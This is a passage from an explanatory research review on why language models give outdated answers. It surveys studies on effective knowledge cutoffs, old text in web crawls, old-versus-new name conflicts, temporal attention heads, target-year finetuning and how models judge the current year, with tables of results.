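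That version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, but the cutoff doesn't fully explain the wrong answer. When the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT answered correctly because this time it searched the web. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) concludes that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decided when to search.

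Stating the date of an answer does little good if the reply also dismisses newer information. Perplexity's reply correctly said that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but it also said that claims of his capture probably came from misinformation.

These single cases don't show how common such denials are. *RealFactBench* (2025) gives a broader measure. GPT-4o's accuracy at checking claims fell from 70% for claims from before its cutoff to 49% for later claims. The drop includes every kind of wrong verdict, not only true claims that the model called false.

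### Why users miss outdated answers, and what harm they do

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2 who coaches the French football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It answered Thomas Tuchel, but the correct answer was Luis Enrique. As with Pochettino and Tottenham, genuine old reports name Tuchel as coach, so a user can catch the error only by checking the reports' dates or by already suspecting that the coach has changed.

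A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is out of date. Elbadry and colleagues used signs of uncertainty in six small models, such as how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next words, to try to detect facts that had changed since training. These methods scored 0.49–0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Outdated sources can also lead models to give answers that used to be correct. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested questions on which the accepted answer had reversed. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of them correctly without documents, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers on medicine. On software questions, outdated documents overturned a smaller share of correct answers, 17–35% depending on the model.

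Audits have found chatbots giving wrong advice on matters where it could cause harm. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. It reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, including on people's rights and entitlements. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, clinicians reviewed 300 answers and found 144 that did not fully reflect a revised guideline. They judged 61 of those clinically incorrect, though not all because of outdated content.

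Harm to people who receive such answers has so far only been inferred. The study by Zeng and colleagues involved no patients, and Vladika and colleagues only warn that outdated medical knowledge could lead to harmful advice. CJR argues that a confident denial of real news may persuade users that someone has manipulated them, but it did not test this on users.

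## Why does a model give the old answer when it has also learned the new one?

Llama 2's answers best match the facts of 2019, even though its data cutoff is September 2022. Zhao and colleagues found this by comparing the largest version's TAQA answers with the correct answers for each year. That version, which has 70 billion weights, had an F1 of 19.8 for 2021 and 17.2 for 2022, but a historical-max F1 of 55.9, so far more of its answers had been correct at some time than were correct for 2021 or 2022. The 2022 score may be low partly because the data stops before the end of that year, but the data should cover all of 2021.

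Zhao and colleagues suspected that pretraining text contains less about the most recent facts than about slightly older ones. When they finetuned copies of the model to target six different years (a remedy described in the next section), the copy targeting 2019 did best, which fits that suspicion. But they did not examine the training data to test this explanation.

### Older facts appear in more documents

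People keep writing about a fact while it is true, and often afterwards. By September 2022, journalists had covered more than five years of Pochettino as Tottenham manager and only ten months of Conte. If a question about the manager has no date, little in it points to the later articles, so the model tends to give the name that appears in the most text.

Other research supports the idea that repetition strengthens a memorised answer. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often facts occurred in a model's training text and tested the model at six points during training. The model was more likely to recall frequent facts, a pattern that appeared early and grew stronger. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave models prompts that contradicted what they had memorised, such as a false capital for a country. Models gave the memorised answer more often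 when the country was a frequent subject in the training data, although the effect varied between models. Neither experiment compared an older and a newer answer to the same question. A later section covers a more direct test, which is to train a model on documents in date order.

### Old text in new web crawls

Adding a recent web crawl to the training data helps less than one might expect, because much of its text is old. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by estimating a model's effective cutoff for a source such as Wikipedia, which they define as the date of the version the model fits best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity. The low point is often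 broad, so it indicates a period rather than an exact month.

RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first LLaMA model, had a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training data, yet it fitted the Wikipedia of mid-2019 best. Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason in the training data because it is public. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose 2023 crawls contain many versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016.

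Developers try to remove duplicate documents, but their software misses many copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. Wikipedia text also turns up on other websites. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site from their data, but the model still fitted Wikipedia as it was in about January 2020.

Newer models show the same lag. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the measurement on five of them and listed the results beside the earlier ones. Four of the models on their list are:

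| Model | Training data ends | Best-fitting Wikipedia version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 |

GPT-J has a small gap because the developers of its training set, the Pile, deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. The Pythia models were also trained on the Pile, with duplicates removed for one version. Standard Pythia had a sharp best fit at March 2020, while the deduplicated version's best fit was earlier and not sharp. This is good evidence for the repetition explanation, since the two versions differ mainly in how many copies of each document they trained on.

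An effective cutoff is specific to one source. For *New York Times* articles, which change little after publication, the fit of models trained on the Pile worsened only in early 2020, when their web data ended. The cutoff is also based on the wording of whole pages, so a model that fits the 2019 wording best may still have learned a particular fact from 2022.

A model's training data can contain little text from the years just before its published cutoff. Zhao and colleagues list the first LLaMA's cutoff as August 2022, but that is the date of its Wikipedia copy, and its web crawls ended in 2020. The model may have had very few chances to learn a fact from 2021.

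### When the newer name is there but ranks second

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a model has learned a newer fact but still ranks it below the old one. They used 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach from 2010 to 2024, taken from Wikidata. Many of these posts are obscure, because "head of government" includes regional governors and the leaders of small places.

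Automatic checks kept only handovers in which the old holder had served at least 180 days and the new one started within 60 days of the old one's departure. The change from Pochettino to Mourinho fits these rules, but the change from Mourinho to Conte does not, because Conte started more than six months after Mourinho left.

The four models were Qwen 2.5 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. All were base models, which have had pretraining but no SFT. For each change, Hossain and colleagues asked an undated question *q*, such as "Who is the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur?", and then a version with a date *d*, such as "As of 2020, who was the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur?" They count a conflict if both of these hold:

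P(old name | *q*) > P(new name | *q*)

P(new name | *q*, *d*) > P(old name | *q*, *d*)

Their written definition asks for a wide margin in the second line, but the count requires only that the new name be ahead.

One name can outrank another even when both are very improbable, so the two conditions don't establish that the model has learned the newer fact. Hossain and colleagues therefore added the filter mentioned earlier, which requires a probability of at least about 5% per token for the new name, and applied it to each model separately.

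| Model | Old name ahead without a date | Changes kept by the filter | Conflicts among those kept | Conflicts recovered by a date prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 81% |

Every conflict is, by definition, a case where the "As of 2020" wording put the new name ahead, so that wording would recover all of them. The date prefix is a different wording that puts "In 2020:" before the undated question. It failed in about a fifth to two fifths of the conflicts, so whether the model gives the newer fact depends partly on phrasing. An instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact, with no date, recovered only 15–42% of the conflicts.

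The timing of the conflicts fits the repetition explanation. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common among changes from 2020 and 2021, which were recent enough for the old name still to dominate the text. Llama 3.1, which has a later cutoff, also had many among changes from 2022 to 2024. However, Hossain and colleagues did not count how often each name occurred in the training data. The conflicts also differed between models, and only six changes were conflicts in all four.

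### Changing the answer from inside the model

Including a date in the question can lead a model to give the newer name, but that doesn't show where in the model this happens. A language model processes a prompt in successive layers, and these four models have 28 or 32. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the internal state, which every layer updates.

Activation patching copies part of this state from one run of the model into another. Hossain and colleagues ran the dated question and saved the state at the last token of the prompt after a given layer. They then ran the undated question and replaced its state at the same point with the saved one. At the most effective layer, this moved the new name ahead of the old one in 72–85% of conflicts, so in those cases the copied state contained enough information to change the answer. Patches in roughly the first 60% of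 the layers had almost no effect.

High rates in the late layers are partly expected, because the model computes its next token from the state at the last position. A patch near the end therefore transfers most of the dated run's result. In Llama 3.1, the most effective layer was the last one. The experiment gives a good idea of how late the date takes effect, but it doesn't establish that the model stores its preference for the old name in those layers.

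Hossain and colleagues also tried a simpler change. They averaged the difference between the dated and undated states over many conflicts to get a single direction in which a date tends to move the state. They then added a multiple of this direction to the state for an undated question. As a control, they added a random direction of the same length, because any disturbance might change the answer when two names are nearly tied.

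In the two Qwen models, the averaged direction changed the answer much more often than the random one (52% of conflicts against 26%, and 62% against 18%). The difference was small in Mistral (29% against 24%) and Llama 3.1 (38% against 31%), so most of the effect in those two could come from disturbing the state in any direction.

Hossain and colleagues tested the edit on organisations and places they had not used to calculate the direction. It recovered 32–54% of conflicts, but it also changed the preferred name in 15–22% of cases where there was no conflict. A date prefix recovered more conflicts than the edit in all four models. The researchers offer the edit as a tool for studying models rather than as a remedy.

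All these recovery rates come from conflicts that the researchers had already found by comparing two known names. A real system would have to recognise a conflict from the question alone. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal states to do this, and it scored 0.47–0.66, where 0.5 is chance. At the setting they used, it caught only 3–23% of the conflicts.

The results may differ for models that have had SFT and for facts other than who holds these five posts. The team had not yet finished its manual audit of a sample of 200 records.

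### How a year in the question reaches the fact

Language models link a year to a fact partly through a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for heads that help with facts that depend on the year, such as David Beckham's team, but not with unchanging ones, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit. They found two of these "temporal heads" in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and one each in Qwen 1.5 and Phi-3-mini.

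Switching off the temporal heads lowered the models' scores on dated facts by about 3 to 9 percentage points, with Llama 2 falling from 29.7% to 25.6%. Scores on unchanging facts and general questions moved by less than one point. Without these heads, Llama 2 often preferred an answer from the wrong year, such as a South Korean president who held office at another time. The heads also respond, though more weakly, to dates described in words, such as "the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens".

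In one demonstration, Park and colleagues saved an attention head's output from prompts that Llama 2 answered correctly and added it to a prompt that the model got wrong. The answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president in the year the prompt asked about. But the models kept most of their score on dated facts without the temporal heads, so other components must also carry information about the date.

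Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, traced how the year in a prompt affects the answer in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They used TempLAMA prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and blocked chosen tokens from attending to the year. They found that information about the year reaches the answer by two routes.

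- In the early and middle layers, the tokens of the subject's name take in the year. When the researchers copied the state of "Ronaldo" from a 2010 prompt into a 2020 prompt, Real Madrid became more likely and Juventus less likely, while clubs from other years changed little.
- From the middle layers onward, the last token of the prompt reads the year directly. The upper layers then turn this information into a preference for one answer.

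The combined effect is roughly the sum of the two effects. Of the prompts where at least one route helped, 73–82% benefited from each route on its own. The route through the subject contributed 64–75% of the combined effect for facts about political and other positions, but 20–46% for facts about sports team membership.

An undated question contains no year for either route to use, which may be why the model gives the most repeated name. Niwa and colleagues studied only facts that a model could already answer correctly for at least two different years, so their results don't explain why a date sometimes fails to help. Their prompts were all in English and began with the year. These models read only from left to right, so a year that comes after a subject's name can't affect how the model processes that name.

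### How much knowledge is unused, and how much is missing?

Hossain and colleagues found that adding a date to the question left most outdated preferences unchanged. Without a date, Llama 3.1 ranked the old name above the new one for 54.0% of all changes. Adding a date reversed the ranking for 7.3% of all changes, or about one in seven of the model's outdated preferences. For the smallest Qwen model, it reversed about one in 22.

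Some of those reversals may be due to chance. The published totals imply that, in the smallest Qwen model, the date moved the new name ahead in 2.4% of changes and the old name ahead in 1.9%. In Llama 3.1, the figures are 7.3% and 2.8%, and this wider gap is better evidence that the date brings out knowledge.

The 54% figure is a poor measure of outdated knowledge, because a model that had never learned either name would still rank the old one higher about half the time. Many of the posts are obscure, so a good part of the 54% probably comes from cases where the model knows neither name.

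The filter's results support the same conclusion. It dropped between 34% and 72% of the changes, depending on the model, because the new name stayed improbable even with a date. Different wording might have brought out some of these names, and the 5% threshold could have been set differently. Conflicts were still a small minority of the remaining changes at other thresholds, making up 7–14% with a threshold of about 14% and 3–9% with one of about 2%.

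Passing the filter is also weak evidence that a model has learned a name well. A three-token name with a probability of 5% per token has a total probability of about one in 8,000. When Hossain and colleagues let the models write freely after a date prefix, the new name appeared in only 1–15% of the conflicts they tested. Base models are bad at answering questions, and many of the replies contained no name, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Even so, a model can give the new name a higher probability than one rival and still be unlikely to produce it.

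Unused knowledge seems to matter much more for large models and widely reported changes. Most models that knew about Vietnam's 2025 reform did far better once the question mentioned it. Zhao and colleagues raised the F1 of Llama 2's largest version for 2022 from 17.2 to 27.4 by changing only the prompt, which named the year and included five example questions with that year's answers. Hossain and colleagues found that conflicts in Llama 3.1 were most common for heads of state, whom the press covers far more than most local leaders. Conflicts made up 23.5% of the head-of-state changes, about three times the model's overall rate.

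## What does finetuning to a target year do?

Target-year finetuning makes a model more likely to answer undated questions with facts from one chosen year. Zhao and colleagues used it to raise the largest Llama 2 model's F1 score against 2022 answers from 17.2 to 27.9. A prompt with five well-chosen examples did almost as well without training. The team asked only undated questions, so the results don't show whether the finetuned model retains the older facts.

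Zhao and colleagues tried three methods: a prompt that points to the target year, finetuning on that year's answers, and finetuning in which the year varies from question to question. All three are meant to elicit facts that the model already has in its weights.

### Prompting with the year and five examples

The five solved examples in the original model's prompt are unrelated to time. One gives Paris as the capital of France, and another gives J.K. Rowling as the writer of *Harry Potter*.

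Time-aware prompting adds the phrase "As of year 2022" before every answer and replaces the general example questions with time-sensitive ones, answered as of the target year. One example for 2022 names Lewis Hamilton and George Russell as Mercedes's Formula One drivers. Zhao and colleagues drew several random sets of five examples from the 200 training questions with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and kept the set that scored best on TAQA's development questions.

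They also tested the two changes separately on the largest version of Llama 2:

| Prompt | F1 on 2022 answers, prompting for 2022 | F1 on 2021 answers, prompting for 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| General examples, no year | 17.2 | 19.8 |
| General examples, with the year | 24.4 | 25.3 |
| Time-sensitive examples, no year | 27.6 | 25.0 |
| Time-sensitive examples, with the year | 27.4 | 25.9 |

Stating the year in the prompt alone produces most of the gain. Five time-sensitive examples with no year in the prompt do about as well or better, seemingly because their answers indicate the period. For example, an answer naming Hamilton and Russell as Mercedes' drivers implies 2022 or later, since they first drove together for the team that year.

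Prompting needs no access to the weights, so it works even on models that a company offers only as an online service. However, it makes every prompt longer, and someone has to keep the examples current. It also leaves the model unchanged, so a user who types only the question still gets the old answer.

### Finetuning on one year's answers

Target-year finetuning is meant to remove the need for a special prompt. For a target year of 2022, it has three steps:

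1. Ask the model each of TAQA's 10,148 training questions with the time-aware prompt for 2022, and sample ten answers.
2. Compare the samples with the correct 2022 answer, and keep the 5,000 questions with the highest F1.
3. Train the model on those questions and their correct 2022 answers, with no year anywhere in the text.

If TAQA contained the Tottenham question, the training example would read "Answer the following question: Who is the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur? The answer is: Antonio Conte". Training adjusts the weights only to make the words of the answer more likely. Zhao and colleagues left out the year because the model could learn to rely on seeing "2022" in the text, and would then go back to its old answers whenever a user left the year out.

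The second step is meant to exclude facts the model never learned. But it keeps the best-matching half of the questions rather than those above a fixed score, so some of the 5,000 may match only partly.

Finetuning uses each question twice, in batches of 128, so it updates the model's weights only about 80 times. That is very little training for learning thousands of new facts, but it may be enough to change which name the model gives when it has already learned several.

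### Choosing a different year for each question

A model finetuned to 2022 has to answer every question as of 2022, including questions for which its knowledge stops at 2020. Adaptive finetuning is meant to teach it to give its most recent answer when it has none for 2022.

For each training question, the researchers start with 2022, Llama 2's cutoff year. They prompt the model to answer for that year, sample ten answers and compare them with the correct answer. If the F1 score is above 0.7, 2022 becomes the target year for that question. If not, they try 2021, then 2020, and so on.

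Suppose the model never produces "Antonio Conte" when prompted for 2022 or 2021, but does produce "José Mourinho" when prompted for 2020. It then trains on this response: "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year 2020, the answer is: José Mourinho". This time the training covers the whole sentence, so the model also learns to state a year. The threshold is fairly strict for people's names, since "Mourinho" alone has an F1 of 0.67 and would not count.

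Stating the year helps readers only if the year is correct. Zhao and colleagues did not check this in their evaluation, since they scored only the words after "the answer is:".

### Results for the largest model

Each method improved on the untouched 70-billion-weight model for both 2021 and 2022:

| Llama 2 70B | F1 on 2022 answers | F1 on 2021 answers | Decayed F1 for 2022 | Historical-max F1 |
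|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 17.2 | 19.8 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| Prompted for 2021 | 19.7 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 56.7 |
| Prompted for 2022 | 27.4 | 23.9 | 40.3 | 54.1 |
| Finetuned to 2021 | 20.8 | 29.2 | 39.3 | 56.7 |
| Finetuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 40.7 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive finetuning | 25.7 | 23.5 | 40.0 | 57.9 |

Finetuning to 2022 raised the F1 score on that year's answers by 62%, but the score is still low, at 27.9%. Because F1 gives credit for partial matches, at most 27.9% of the replies can have matched the 2022 answer exactly. The historical-max score is about twice as high, so many replies still fit some other year better than 2022.

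For 2022, finetuning beat the full prompt by only 0.5 points and the five examples without a year by only 0.3. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error, and differences this small could be due to chance. For 2021, the lead was a more convincing 3.3 points. The practical advantage of finetuning is that the model gives its newer answers to a plain question.

A model finetuned to one year is less accurate on an adjacent year than a model finetuned to that adjacent year. The model finetuned to 2022 scored 23.7 on 2021 answers, 5.5 points less than the model finetuned to 2021. The 2021 model scored 20.8 on 2022 answers, 7.1 points less than the 2022 model. Both still scored higher on both years than the model without finetuning, but a developer who wants answers for a new year therefore has to repeat the training with that year's answers.

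Adaptive finetuning scored 2.2 points lower than finetuning to 2022 on 2022 answers but 2.5 points higher on historical-max F1, so more of its answers had been true at some time. Many of the extra matches must be with older answers, because decayed F1 was slightly lower (40.0 against 40.7), and it should have risen if the method had mainly replaced wrong answers with ones that were a year or two old.

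General finetuning did not have the same effect as finetuning to a target year. Tülu 2, a generally finetuned version of Llama 2 70B, scored 16.2 on 2022 answers, and its best year was still 2019. ChatGPT, however, scored highest on 2021, the year its training data ended. Post-trained models can therefore differ in how far their answers lag behind their cutoff.

### Does the model use what it already knew?

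A higher score doesn't prove that finetuning drew out what the model had already learned. The model might have memorised answers from the training questions, or just learned to reply in the right format.

TAQA's training and test questions come from separate pages, which already makes memorising unlikely. Zhao and colleagues also measured how close in meaning each test question was to the nearest training question. The gain from finetuning did not grow with this similarity, but it did grow with the popularity of the Wikipedia page behind the question. This fits the idea that finetuning elicits knowledge the model already has, since a model has probably read more about popular subjects and so has more unused knowledge of them.

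To test the effect of format, Zhao and colleagues finetuned two more copies of the 70-billion-weight model. They trained the first on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, and the second on TAQA questions, each paired with the correct answer for a randomly chosen year. Neither copy moved towards 2022. The first matched the answers for 2017 best, with an F1 of 29.4, and the second matched those for 2015 best, with an F1 of only 18.9.

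The random-year copy was trained on the same kind of question and the same short format as the target-year models, but its best score was below the 23.0 that the model reached for 2019 without finetuning. Format alone therefore can't explain the target-year models' gain, and it seems to matter that all the training answers come from the same year. The comparison isn't perfect, because training on random years may also teach a model to give answers from different years.

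The copy finetuned on Natural Questions scored 29.4 for 2017, higher than the 27.9 that the target-year model reached for 2022, although nobody was aiming for 2017. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the people who built Natural Questions relied heavily on information from around that time. If so, developers may accidentally shift a model's default year whenever they finetune it on questions with answers from one period.

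The team also checked whether it mattered which questions the model trained on. Using the 13-billion-weight version, it compared the full training set with four ways of choosing 5,000 questions:

| Training questions | F1 on 2022 answers |
|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 13.0 |
| All 10,148 | 19.8 |
| 5,000 at random | 19.5 |
| 5,000 from the most popular pages | 19.9 |
| 5,000 that the model answered most confidently | 19.5 |
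| 5,000 that the model answered most correctly | 20.5 |

Zhao and colleagues argue that training on questions the model can already answer works best because finetuning brings out existing knowledge. Otherwise, they reason, the full training set should have done best, since it contains more facts. This evidence is weak because extra training facts would not help much anyway on test questions from other pages, and the random selection achieved 6.5 of the 7.5 points gained. The paper also reports two historical-max scores, 45.5 and 46.5, for what appears to be the same finetuned model, a larger difference than the 0.7 points between the best selection and the full training set.

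The selection might still make the model less likely to invent answers, which target-year F1 would not show.

### Smaller models and a second team's results

Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, repeated the finetuning on all three sizes of Llama 2. The table gives F1 on 2022 answers before and after finetuning to 2022, on the full set of 9,000 test questions:

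| Llama 2 | Zhao and colleagues | Govindan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 10.4 → 17.6 | 9.6 → 12.0 |
| 13B | 13.0 → 20.5 | 9.8 → 13.7 |
| 70B | 17.2 → 27.9 | 13.0 → 17.7 |

In the original experiment, the largest model gained the most points, but the smallest had the largest relative gain (69%). After finetuning, the 7-billion-parameter model did as well on 2022 answers as the model ten times its size did without finetuning.

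Govindan and colleagues also found a gain at every size, but it was only a third to a half as large. They trained with batches of 8 questions instead of 128. They also lacked the hardware to train all the weights of the largest model, so they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They expect that full finetuning would have scored higher. But their models also scored lower before finetuning, so the prompts or the scoring probably differed too. The cause is hard to trace because Zhao and colleagues have released the TAQA questions but, according to the project's page, are still preparing their code.

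Govindan and colleagues focused mainly on a method that needs no finetuning. They ran short texts such as "2022" and "recent" through the model and saved its internal states. While the model processed a question, they added the state for "2022" and subtracted a smaller multiple of the state for "recent" at several layers. This resembles the averaged direction of Hossain and colleagues but requires no set of known conflicts.

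The new method raised F1 on 2022 answers to 12.3, 12.9 and 19.1 for the three model sizes. These scores are close to the team's own finetuning results, and higher for the largest model. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the researchers chose which layers to change partly by how well changing them worked on 1,000 of the test questions. Preparing the states took less than a tenth of a second, compared with about half an hour of finetuning for the largest model. However, changing several layers made each answer take about two and a half times as long.

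### Finetuning to earlier years

Finetuning can also move a model's answers into the past. Zhao and colleagues finetuned the 70-billion-weight model to six different years and scored each version on its own year's answers:

| Target year | F1 on that year's answers | Historical-max F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 29.0 | 57.8 |
| 2015 | 32.4 | 58.9 |
| 2019 | 33.0 | 58.4 |
| 2021 | 29.2 | 56.7 |
| 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
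| 2023 | 22.0 | 53.2 |

The model finetuned to 2010 scored 2.8 times as high on that year's answers as the original model. Llama 2 evidently stored many facts from 2010 that it did not give by default. Although 2010 is more distant, it was easier to target than 2022, which is consistent with the repetition explanation in the previous section.

The score for 2023 shows that F1 can overstate a model's knowledge. Llama 2's pretraining data can't have contained the results of 2023's competitions or appointments, so the 22.0 must come largely from answers that had not changed since 2022, partial matches and lucky guesses. Some TAQA answers are also easy to extrapolate. Govindan and colleagues mention a question about the latest edition of an awards ceremony, where the number goes up by one in most years. The score of 27.9 for 2022 is therefore less impressive than it would be if a model without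 the relevant knowledge scored zero.

Historical-max F1 was highest for the 2015 target and fell steadily for later targets. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the answers for 2015 conflict least with what the model learned in pretraining. Another likely reason is that a model finetuned to a year it learned little about guesses more often, and an invented name doesn't match the correct answer for any year.

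### Does the older knowledge survive?

The experiments with earlier years show that the original model contained a lot of older knowledge. They don't show how much of it would remain after an update to 2022, because the team finetuned a separate copy of the original model for each year.

The only evidence on what happens to older knowledge is historical-max F1, which fell from 55.9 to 55.4 when the largest model was finetuned to 2022. Every test question was undated, so this small drop doesn't show whether the model can still give the right answer for an earlier year. It might still answer "Pochettino" when asked who coached Tottenham in 2015, or it might have learned from thousands of examples to reply "Conte" whatever the year. Zhao and colleagues did not test unchanged facts either.

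A fall in historical-max F1 wouldn't prove that a model had lost knowledge. Prompting the largest model for 2022 reduced the score by 1.8 points, more than finetuning did, even though a prompt can't erase anything from the weights. Govindan and colleagues found a larger drop when they tested the 7-billion-weight model on 1,000 selected questions. Finetuning to 2022 reduced its historical-max F1 from 83.8 to 75.4, while putting the year in the prompt without finetuning reduced it to 68.3. Some decline was inevitable because the team had chosen questions on which the untouched model happened to do well.

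A rise in historical-max F1 is just as hard to interpret, because a guess that happens to match an old answer raises the score even though the model knows no more than before. On the same 1,000 questions, the 13-billion-weight model replied "I don't know" 110 times before finetuning and only three times after finetuning to 2022. Every training question had come with an answer, so the model had probably learned always to give one. Govindan and colleagues note that the finetuned model may have become overconfident. This could be a real problem for users, but F1 doesn't capture it, because a wrong name and "I don't know" both score zero.

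Zhao and colleagues raise the possibility of forgetting. When they finetuned to 2022, historical-max F1 rose by 2.0 points in the smallest model and 1.0 in the middle one, but fell by 0.5 in the largest. They suggest that the largest model had memorised more and so had more to forget. These differences are small, and changes in how often each model guesses could also produce them.

Only dated questions could show whether an old answer survives an update that leaves it out. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tests a different update method and includes dated questions about replaced facts, on which its models scored up to 0.954 out of 1. However, the training data also contained questions about the old facts, so the result shows that a model can learn both answers, but not that it keeps the old one without such training.

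### Do the results hold for newer models?

The finetuning results come from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and may not hold for models from 2025 and 2026. Govindan and colleagues appear to have published the only replication, and they also used Llama 2.

In the most similar newer experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues finetuned copies of the small model OLMo 2 1B on data in which they had shifted all the years. They measured which year the copies treated as the present, rather than whether the copies gave that year's facts. The next section describes the results.

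Suitable test questions for newer models now exist. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, 2026) built a set of about 26,000 questions with answers from 2010 to 2025. They used it to look for parts of small models, including Qwen3 4B, that respond to particular years. They did not finetune the models to a target year.

More recent evidence on prompting is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that a date prefix rarely does harm in base models released since Llama 2. When the model had no conflict between an old and a new name, adding the date left its preferred name unchanged 93–98% of the time.

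In Phan and Nguyen's tests on Vietnam's provinces, most models still gave the old province when the system prompt included a date. The exceptions were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer. Depending on the model, these four gave only the old province in 6–70% of answers without a date, and in 0–38% with a date after the reform. A developer can't assume that the year alone will help a current model as much as it helped Llama 2.

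## Does finetuning change what year the model takes it to be?

Finetuning easily changes the year a model gives when asked the date, but it has much less effect on the year at which its verbs switch from past to present tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured both in the same models, and none of the methods they tried reliably shifted both years together.

A model finetuned to 2022 may give the right answers for that year without treating it as the present in other ways. Zhao and colleagues inferred from the model's scores that finetuning adjusts its "internal state" so that it uses more of its recent knowledge. The scores only measure answers to questions, so they don't show whether that state includes a date.

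### The stated year and the verb year

The stated year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten requests, such as "As of today, what is the year?", took the model's most probable year for each, and averaged them. For base models, they used unfinished sentences instead, such as "Today, the year is".

The verb year comes from the prompt "In [year] there", which a verb nearly always follows. The researchers added up the model's probabilities for "was" and "were" (past) and for "is", "are" and "will" (present or future). The verb year is the first year *y* for which

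P(past | *y*) < P(present or future | *y*).

Someone writing in 2022 would continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2030 there" with "will", so the year at which the continuation switches from "was" to "will" roughly indicates the year of writing. Six other sentence openings gave similar results.

In base models, the verb year is close to the end of the pretraining data. Across 13 base models, it was off by about 10 months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the best-fitting Wikipedia version. Llama 3.1 8B's verbs, for example, switch in 2022, a year before its data ends. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only to about nine months, mostly because OLMo 2 7B then switched in January 2029, five years too late.

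### Where the two years come from

OLMo 2's training data is public, so the researchers could compare the verb year with the text the model was trained on. Pretraining had two stages, the first on a large collection of web text and the second on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. From the first stage to the second, the verb year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the 1B model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7B model. In samples of the data, the year at which "In [year] there" switched from mostly past to mostly present or future verbs rose from 2020 to 2024. The verb year therefore seems to follow the wording of the pretraining text, and training after pretraining barely changed it.

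OLMo 2 1B's answers about the current year became consistent only during SFT. After pretraining, its answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After SFT, it answered all ten with 2023, the most frequent year in the SFT data. The average probability it assigned to the year it gave rose from 6% to 60%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated SFT on altered data to separate the effect of learning to answer questions from the effect of the years in the examples. They first removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more. The resulting model gave 2021 each time it named a year, but with a probability of only 19%. They then trained eight copies on data with all such numbers shifted by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The stated year moved with the data and was within a year of the target in every copy. Learning to answer questions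 thus seems to make the model settle on one year, and the years in the examples determine which.

The two years also depend on different processes inside the model. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers found that a single direction in the internal state at the last token of the year controls the tense. Copying the state along this direction from a prompt about another year usually changed the verb to suit that year. They found no equivalent direction for the stated year, because the tokens and layers that affected it varied with the wording of the question.

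### Attempts to move both years

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways of changing what year OLMo 2 1B takes it to be: a system prompt stating the year, SFT on the shifted data, and knowledge editing. They aimed one set of edits at the stated year and another at the verb year. Each cell below gives the stated year, then the verb year.

| Target year | System prompt | Shifted SFT data | Edit to stated year | Edit to verb year |
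|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
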